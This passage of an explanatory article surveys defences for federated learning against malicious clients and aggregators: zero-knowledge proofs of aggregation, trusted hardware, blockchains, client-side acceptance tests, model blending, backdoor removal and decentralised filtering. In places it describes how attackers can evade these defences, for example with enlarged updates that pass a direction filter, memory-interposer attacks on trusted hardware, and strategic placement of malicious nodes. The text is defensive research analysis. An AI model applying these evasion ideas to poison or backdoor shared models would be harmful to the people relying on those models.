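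Outsiders don't learn which updates the rule rejected or how many, so attackers can't use that feedback to stay just above the threshold. Finally, the aggregator opens the commitments to the new model, so clients can check that they received the model the proof describes. The aggregator still sees every update in plain form, and Lesaignoux and colleagues leave privacy from the aggregator to future work.

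#### What the filter misses

The filter checks only an update's direction. The protocol restores each accepted update's original length before averaging, and limits that length only enough to prevent arithmetic overflow. At the threshold of 0.903 used in the timing tests, an accepted update can have a sideways component as large as 43 per cent of its length. An attacker who enlarged such an update a hundredfold could therefore still dominate the average, and the aggregator could truthfully prove that it had followed the rule. Proving that each length is below a sensible limit would add little overhead, since it needs only one range check per client.

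None of the six attacks in the accuracy tests exploited this weakness deliberately, and none planted a backdoor. Across these attacks and three datasets, the provable rule's accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points below that of FedAvg without an attack. *FLAegis*, the earlier rule that is hard to prove, lost 1.8 points, so making the rule provable lowered accuracy by about one more point. The median lost 2.8 points and Krum 4.1. Lesaignoux and colleagues therefore rank their rule ahead of the median, but it did better only on the handwritten characters, while the median lost less on tweets and artificial data.

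#### What the proof costs

The table gives the estimated times on a cloud server.

| Weights in the model | Clients | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 s | 86 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s |

The proving times are not entirely consistent, so it is safer to read them as orders of magnitude. Making the model ten times larger adds only 36 per cent to the proving time with 100 clients but multiplies it by five with 1,000. Half an hour per round with 1,000 clients could be acceptable for medical imaging, where collecting the data takes far longer, and Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest this kind of use.

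These figures also leave out a check that matters when the aggregator is malicious. In the basic protocol, the aggregator checks that each client scaled its update correctly, so it could exempt a client it controls. To prevent this, every client can prove that it scaled its update correctly. With 100 clients and 100,000 weights, each client would need about 16 seconds to produce this proof, and a verifier would need another 17 seconds, nearly tripling the verification time.

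### Trusted hardware

Some processors can offer similar assurance without a long mathematical proof. They have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. Through remote attestation, the processor uses the chip's own key to sign a hash of the program running there. A client compares this hash with that of the published program and sends its update only if they match. The program can apply Krum, the median or any other rule at close to normal speed, and can also keep the updates private.

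Google's confidential federated computation takes a similar approach. A phone encrypts its contribution before uploading it. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to programs that an agreed policy allows. Google publishes the code so that outsiders can inspect what those programs do.

Attestation shows which program ran, but the operator still controls which updates reach it. A malicious operator can withhold an honest client's update, and the program will correctly aggregate the rest. Trusted hardware therefore needs a fixed list of participants and a common record, as commitments do.

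Attacks published in 2025 weaken the assurance. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, extract secrets from a protected area using a device placed between the machine and its memory. Both work because current processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. A robust fix would require new hardware, which *TEE Anchor* considers unrealistic as of 2026.

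Some of the secrets at risk are keys that attestation relies on. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail could extract such a key from an Intel system. The paper also demonstrates a software-only attack on one generation of AMD processors. Someone with an attestation key may be able to sign a statement that the approved program is running while a different program produces the model, and clients would see nothing wrong.

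The 2025 attacks need physical access to the machine. A remote hacker lacks that access, but a malicious aggregator may own the machine. The hardware offers better protection if an independent data centre houses it, but clients then have to trust the data centre as well as the chip's manufacturer.

### Who validates the chain?

Several designs use a blockchain to audit aggregators. TrustChain, a 2025 design for federated learning without a permanent server, scores potential aggregators on their past behaviour and audits each aggregator after it has combined the clients' updates. The audit measures how strongly the new model depends statistically on those updates. A model unrelated to the updates should fail this test, but a correct average with a small backdoor added still depends on them almost as strongly. A statistical audit is therefore a weaker safeguard than a proof of the exact calculation.

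In a blockchain version of zkFL, miners, who maintain the chain but do not aggregate, verify the proof and record a hash of the commitment to the new model. Clients look up the hash instead of doing the long verification themselves. Storing only a hash also reduces fees. On the Ethereum blockchain, storing a one-megabyte model would cost at least 625 million units of gas (the measure of its fees), while storing a hash costs 20,000.

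Clients then have to wait until the entry is final. Wang and colleagues put the wait at about an hour on Bitcoin and 15 minutes on Ethereum, so 500 rounds would include about 21 days of waiting on Bitcoin or five on Ethereum. A private network can be much faster. In the tests of *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning*, which used 100 and 200 nodes, generating a block took less than 0.7 seconds.

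A small private network makes it more likely that the same parties serve as aggregators and validators. In a system with 200 nodes that requires votes from two thirds of them, an attacker with 134 nodes can approve a false model. If the rules make aggregators serve as validators, as in many pooled designs, then every validator is malicious when every aggregator is.

A proof that anyone can check reduces this danger, because a client that doubts the vote can check the proof for itself. The client still needs to know that it has the same list of commitments as everyone else. Malicious validators could refuse to record some clients' commitments, or show different versions of the chain to different clients. The chain is therefore most useful when its validators are independent of the aggregators, as on a large public blockchain, and when clients use it as a shared record without relying on the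 vote.

### Why no check can guarantee a result

Aggregators that cannot get a false model past the checks can still refuse to publish any model. This is obvious when no aggregator is honest, but Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that a related problem begins as soon as half the machines are faulty. In Cleve's task, several machines exchange messages to agree on a random bit, which should stay random even if some of them cheat.

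Consider two machines that each keep a fallback bit, to use if the other one stops responding. Before the first message, the two bits are independent, so they need not agree. By the end they usually do. Some message in between must therefore bring them closer together, and a cheating machine can look at its own bit at that point and decide whether to continue or quit. If the machines would normally agree with probability ½ + ε after r rounds, Cleve shows that one of them can bias the other's result by at least

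ε / (4r + 1).

When the machines always agree, ε is ½, so with ten rounds the bias is at least 1.2 percentage points. More rounds can reduce the bias but never make it negligible. With more than two machines, a faulty half can act as one cheating machine. For the same reason, no general method of joint computation can guarantee that either everyone or nobody receives the result once half the machines may be malicious.

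This matters for any defence that relies on a random draw, such as one that assigns clients to pools or picks the next coordinator. The loss can be much larger than 1.2 points if aggregators see the complete draw before they decide whether to continue. If 10 per cent of clients are malicious and the draw forms three random pools of 25, the chance that every pool contains a malicious client is about 80 per cent. That chance rises to about 96 per cent if an aggregator can cancel one draw and force another. A system that restarts after every interruption can therefore help the attacker.

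Such interruptions are easier to discourage if everyone can see who caused them. Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* that many applications, such as auctions and electronic voting, require everyone to be able to identify a malicious party and hold it accountable. A false proof signed by an aggregator is good evidence of who cheated. Silence is weaker evidence, because a network failure looks the same.

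With checking, clients can thus see a refusal or halt instead of unknowingly accepting a corrupted aggregate, but they may be left without a new model. In the example with updates of 2, 5 and −1, they can reject a false sum of 9 but cannot force the aggregator to release the correct sum of 6. That sum would also pass every check if the third client had poisoned its update of −1.

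## What can clients do when they cannot trust any aggregate?

A client that distrusts every aggregator can still train a model on its own data. Whether it can safely gain more depends on which messages it can authenticate. Barak, Canetti and colleagues (2005), in *Secure Computation Without Authentication*, studied networks in which an attacker can intercept and replace every message. Such an attacker can isolate each honest party and impersonate all the others to it, so an honest majority does not help.

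### Why a client can be sure only of its own data

Suppose ten hospitals train a model through malicious aggregators and cannot recognise one another's messages. The aggregators can invent nine hospitals with made-up patients and run ordinary federated training between them and the first real hospital. That hospital receives the same messages it would if the nine others were real, so any test it applies to those messages and its own data gives the same result, and it ends up with the same model. If the other real hospitals treat very different patients from the invented ones, one model cannot suit both groups, so the first hospital cannot be sure of learning anything about the others' patients.

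A similar argument applies if the hospital only wants a model for its own patients. No method can guarantee a better model than the hospital could train alone if the aggregators may send anything. Such a guarantee would have to hold even if they sent results computed from random, invented patients. But the hospital could invent those patients and compute the results itself, so using the method on them would just be another way of training alone, and could not beat the best such way. The most the hospital can be sure of getting is therefore the best model it can train alone, which it can always get by ignoring the aggregators.

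*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) also concludes that adding a large untrusted dataset to a small verified one cannot help without some assumption about the untrusted data. If a known share of the untrusted data is genuine, list-decodable learning can produce a list of m candidate answers, and the number of verified examples needed to choose among them grows only with the logarithm of m. Malicious aggregators that control every message can break this assumption by making all the candidates false.

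Clients can limit the attack even if they cannot recognise one another at first. In the protocol of Barak and colleagues, each party sends out a key for checking its signatures, then signs the list of all the keys it received. Two parties that hold each other's genuine keys but different lists will notice the difference and stop. The attacker can still split the parties into groups, but it must fix the groups at the start and cannot alter messages within a group unnoticed. Two hospitals could expose the split by comparing their lists by phone. Once they hold genuine keys, they can sign their updates, although the aggregators can still withhold those updates.

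### Testing a model before adopting it

A client can train a model alone, then try to improve on that baseline without risking much performance. It holds back some labelled examples from training and adopts a received model only if that model scores at least as well on them as its own. The local model should start from weights the aggregators did not choose, because a backdoor in the starting model might survive local training. Clients could generate a common starting model from a public random number.

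The held-out examples give only an estimate of accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true accuracy lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ, if the n examples are a random sample. With 500 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 6.1 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 examples, which few clients can spare.

Comparing two models adds uncertainty because both scores are estimates. If a received model ties with the local one on 500 examples, the same inequality shows only that the received model is unlikely to be more than 11 points worse. That is a worst-case figure, and if one model is right and the other wrong on only 50 of the examples, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 2.3 points.

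Repeated tests give an attacker more chances to get a bad model accepted. If a client tests 100 models on the same 500 examples, the margin of error on each accuracy estimate must grow from 6.1 to 9.1 points for all 100 estimates to hold together. Even the wider margin assumes that the aggregator does not learn the results. It may infer from the client's next update whether the client adopted the model, and adjust the next model accordingly. The client should also compare each received model with its local model, not with the last one it adopted. Otherwise, a series of slightly worse models could each pass the test and together cause a large drop in accuracy.

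The test protects main-task accuracy, which the held-out examples measure directly, but like PoFL's contest it can miss a backdoor. A random sample of 500 pictures would contain none of the rare green cars from the 2018 experiments about 78 per cent of the time. If it contained one, misclassifying it would lower the score by only 0.2 percentage points.

The test also reveals little about how an update affects data the client never sees, so it protects the client's own task better than the shared one. When Raynal and Troncoso gave a participant examples of only two of the ten digits, about half of the updates it accepted were harmful. Its judgement improved markedly only once it had examples of eight digits. They measured harm on all ten digits, however, so a client that only ever encounters two might lose nothing by accepting these updates.

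Clients can pool their judgements of a model. BaFFLe, a defence against malicious clients, asks clients to check each new model on their own data, and the server rejects the model if enough of them object. *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (Cajaraville-Aboy et al., 2024) describes a similar system, SIREN, in which clients monitor the shared model's accuracy and raise an alarm when it behaves abnormally. Both systems rely on the server to act on the warnings, and a malicious server can ignore them. To protect themselves from such a server, clients would have to send their warnings directly to each other, or each refuse the model on its own.

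### Blending local and shared models

With an acceptance test, a client can only accept or reject a whole model. It can instead combine what it receives with its own data, giving them weights of λ and 1 − λ. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues, 2024) works out how large λ should be when some clients are malicious.

Their simplest case is estimating an average, such as the mean recovery time of a hospital's patients:

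estimate = (1 − λ) · own average + λ · robust average of all clients.

The hospital's own average is noisy because it has few patients. The shared average is less noisy, but it describes other hospitals' patients too, and attackers can shift it. Minimising an upper bound on the squared error gives

λ = v / ((1 + κ)v + b² + κΔ²).

Here v is essentially the variance of the hospital's own average, b is the distance between its true mean and the honest clients' overall mean, and Δ² is the variance of the honest clients' true means. As before, κ measures the robust rule's worst-case error.

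The table applies this formula to their simulation set-up, in which 600 clients each have 20 measurements with a standard deviation of 15. It uses their approximation κ = f / (n − 2f).

| Malicious clients | Standard deviation of clients' true means | Best weight on the shared average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.59 |
| 150 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.33 |

Attackers and differences between clients both reduce the value of collaboration, but it can still help in this setting. In the simulations, the best weights followed trends similar to the formula's. With 150 malicious clients, choosing λ well halved the error compared with using local data alone.

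For classification, the corresponding formula sets λ to zero once the clients' data differ by more than the uncertainty from having little local data. A client with plenty of data therefore has less reason to collaborate. Allouah and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and phishing detection with 20 clients, where the malicious ones reversed their updates. When nine clients were malicious, robust federated learning alone scored below 50 per cent, and local training could do better. With three or six malicious clients and little local data, a mixture of the two worked best on the digits.

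These results cover only malicious clients, and they assume that those clients are a minority and that somebody applies the robust rule honestly. Blending alone gives no protection against a malicious aggregator. If a client's own average is 10 and the aggregator sends 1,000, even a weight λ of 0.1 moves the estimate to 109. The client could first limit the received value to within a distance r of its own, so that blending moves the estimate by at most λr. It could also try several values of λ, including zero, and keep the one that works best on held-out data, although choosing among eleven values would widen the 6.1-point margin to 7.8 points. Neither safeguard includes a check for backdoors.

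Later work tries to identify which clients are worth learning from. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) chooses each client's collaborators during training by comparing gradients, and presents resistance to malicious clients as a wider benefit. *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) addresses attackers explicitly. It assumes that clients fall into several groups whose members have similar data, and that an adversary can overwrite some clients' data. Even a small fraction of corrupted clients can then outnumber an honest group. For example, if five of 100 clients specialise in a rare disease, ten corrupted clients could pose as a group twice as large.

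The proposed method filters out suspicious data, clusters the rest, and lets each client use its own data as verified samples, much as Charikar and colleagues use verified data. Under the assumed model of the data, collaboration almost always reduces the error. Like their result, this one depends on an assumption about how much of the other data is genuine.

### Removing a backdoor during local training

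Some client-side defences try to clean a received model instead of rejecting it. In FL-WBC (2021), each client looks for the parts of the parameter space where an attack has a lasting effect and perturbs them during local training. In FLIP (2023), clients search for small input changes that push the model towards a particular class. They treat these changes as possible triggers and train the model to give the right label despite them. Both defences target malicious clients, not a malicious aggregator.

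*SPFL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023) compared FL-WBC with its own client-side defence in tests with ten clients, where only clients carried out attacks. With FL-WBC, a backdoor planted in a single round did not last as long, but its success rate kept rising when the attackers repeated the attack. FL-WBC also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to ten percentage points, even without an attack.

SPFL gives each client two models. The "teacher" is the client's own model from the previous round, and the "student" is the newly received one. The client trains both on its own clean data, and each also learns to match the other's outputs. The client also trains the student to rely on the same parts of the image as the teacher. If a backdoored student relies on a white square in the corner while the teacher relies on the object, this training shifts the student's attention back to the object. The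 client averages the two models' outputs to make its predictions.

With SPFL, the backdoor's success rate stayed near 10 per cent even when nine of the ten clients were malicious. That is about the share of test images that belong to the attacker's class anyway. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was one to three points higher than with FedAvg under the same attacks. But the defence depends heavily on its attention step. When Liu and colleagues removed it, five attackers raised the success rate to 100 per cent on handwritten digits and 97 per cent on CIFAR-10. The triggers were patterns of pixels, which stand out in a map of the model's attention. A trigger that is part of the object, such as racing stripes on a car, might be harder to correct. The tests also used existing attacks, not ones designed to evade SPFL.

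Liu and colleagues allow for a malicious server in their threat model, but none of their experiments includes one. The test with nine malicious clients comes fairly close, because they supply 90 per cent of the average. But a malicious aggregator could also send each client a different model and plant a backdoor in the initial model, from which every client's first teacher is derived.

### Learning without an aggregator

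Clients can also combine models themselves. In decentralised federated learning, each client exchanges models with a set of neighbours and computes its own average, so no aggregator can give it a false result. A malicious neighbour can still send a harmful model, or send different models to different clients. Clients need to authenticate their neighbours; otherwise, whoever carries the messages could impersonate all of them.

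A client cannot see the whole network, so many defences use its own model as the reference. ClippedGossip, also called self-centred clipping, moves any model that is too far from the client's own to within a set limit of it. Suppose a client has a weight of 0.65, its three neighbours send 0.67, 0.64 and 3.15, and the limit is 0.05. The 3.15 becomes 0.70, and the average of all four values is 0.665.

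BALANCE, a design by Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, rejects distant models completely. In round t of T, client i accepts neighbour j's model if

‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ≤ γ · exp(−κt/T) · ‖wᵢ‖,

and then takes

w_new = α · wᵢ + (1 − α) · average of the accepted models.

In this formula, κ sets how quickly the limit tightens and is unrelated to the earlier robustness number. With the default settings γ = 0.3 and κ = 1, the client accepts models that differ from its own by up to 30 per cent of its own model's length at first, and up to 11 per cent by the end. In the example, it accepts 0.67 and 0.64 and rejects 3.15. With α = 0.5, the new weight is 0.6525.

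Fang and colleagues ran most of their tests with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and ten neighbours per client. They measured the highest error rate among the honest clients. On handwritten digits, a plain average had an error rate of 10 per cent without an attack and at least 90 per cent under six of the seven attacks. The median's error rate reached 66 per cent. Krum's was at most 15 per cent under six attacks but reached 90 per cent under the seventh. Krum also requires the number of malicious neighbours each client has, which BALANCE does not. Fang and colleagues report that BALANCE outperformed the existing methods. All the attackers were clients, because decentralised learning has no separate aggregator.

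#### What the guarantee covers

Fang and colleagues also prove a limit on the average squared gradient of each honest client's model, which should approach zero as training settles. The part of the limit that comes from neighbours is

4γρψ(1 − α) / η,

where η is the learning rate, ρ is the largest possible gradient and ψ the largest possible model length. The number of attackers does not appear, because an accepted model must be close to the client's own however many neighbours are malicious. The term falls to zero when α = 1, which means that the client ignores its neighbours. The theorem therefore limits the harm that neighbours can do but does not show that they help.

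The theorem's bound is very loose, even as a limit on harm. With the settings used for handwritten digits, the term is 2,000ρψ. The squared gradient cannot exceed ρ², so the theorem adds nothing unless ρ is more than 2,000 times ψ. The experiments are much better evidence for BALANCE than the proof.

Clipping can also fail badly in practice. Raynal and Troncoso trained a model to predict steering angles from photographs of the road, with eleven vehicles, one of them malicious. Under ClippedGossip, the honest vehicles' models predicted only positive angles that were much too small. The error was about 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the study they were reproducing. Some of the difference may not come from the attack, because they trained for only a tenth as long as that study.

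#### Newer filters

Later designs add more checks or reduce traffic. WFAgg, by Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues, passes each neighbour's model through several filters and also checks how models change over time. They tested it against malicious clients, but only when every client's data had the same distribution.

*Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the amount of data that clients must download before they can reject a neighbour's model. A client with 299 neighbours and a model of 60 million weights would receive 72 gigabytes per round. In the paper's design, SketchGuard, neighbours first send a short numerical summary, or sketch, of their models. The client downloads a full model only if the neighbour's sketch is close enough to the client's own.

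A malicious neighbour could design a harmful model with a harmless-looking sketch, or lie about the sketch. SketchGuard therefore makes clients commit to their models before anyone knows the random numbers that determine the sketches. Clients also check each full model they download against its sketch, and ban the sender if the two do not match. In tests with malicious clients, SketchGuard transferred 30 per cent less data than exchanging full models, and its error rate stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the uncompressed filter's.

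#### How many neighbours must be honest?

Designs differ in how many malicious neighbours a client can have. Fang and colleagues assume that the honest clients would remain connected to one another if all the malicious ones were removed, so a client can have nine malicious neighbours and one honest one. Rangwala and colleagues require a majority of every client's neighbours to be honest, so a client with ten neighbours can have at most four malicious ones.

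Good test data can reduce the number of honest participants a defence needs. The defence in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) needs only one honest client, but it also needs an honest server with trustworthy data. In a decentralised network, a client could try to replace the server and use its own data, but the defence would work only as well as those data represent the task.

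Fake identities make an honest majority harder to maintain, and Rangwala and colleagues count them towards the limit. If fake accounts make up 30 per cent of a network and every client has ten randomly chosen neighbours, about 15 per cent of the honest clients have at least five malicious neighbours and so lack an honest majority. These clients can pass a harmful model to others whose neighbours are mostly honest.

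An attacker that can choose its neighbours does more damage with fewer accounts. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) simulated 50 clients, five of them malicious, that took plain averages for 30 rounds. They placed the attackers where these would most influence honest clients, directly or through other honest clients. Compared with random placement, this raised the backdoor's average success rate from 20 to 60 per cent in a network with a few highly connected clients, and from 17 to 61 per cent in one with a dense core and a sparse edge.

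Gabrielli and Tolomei report that strategically placing attackers in the network also remains effective against robust aggregation rules. Earlier tests often ignored placement. The ClippedGossip tests attached attackers to randomly chosen clients in some networks, and the BALANCE tests fixed the attackers' positions without looking for the most harmful ones. Both sets of results may therefore underestimate the harm a well-placed attacker can do.
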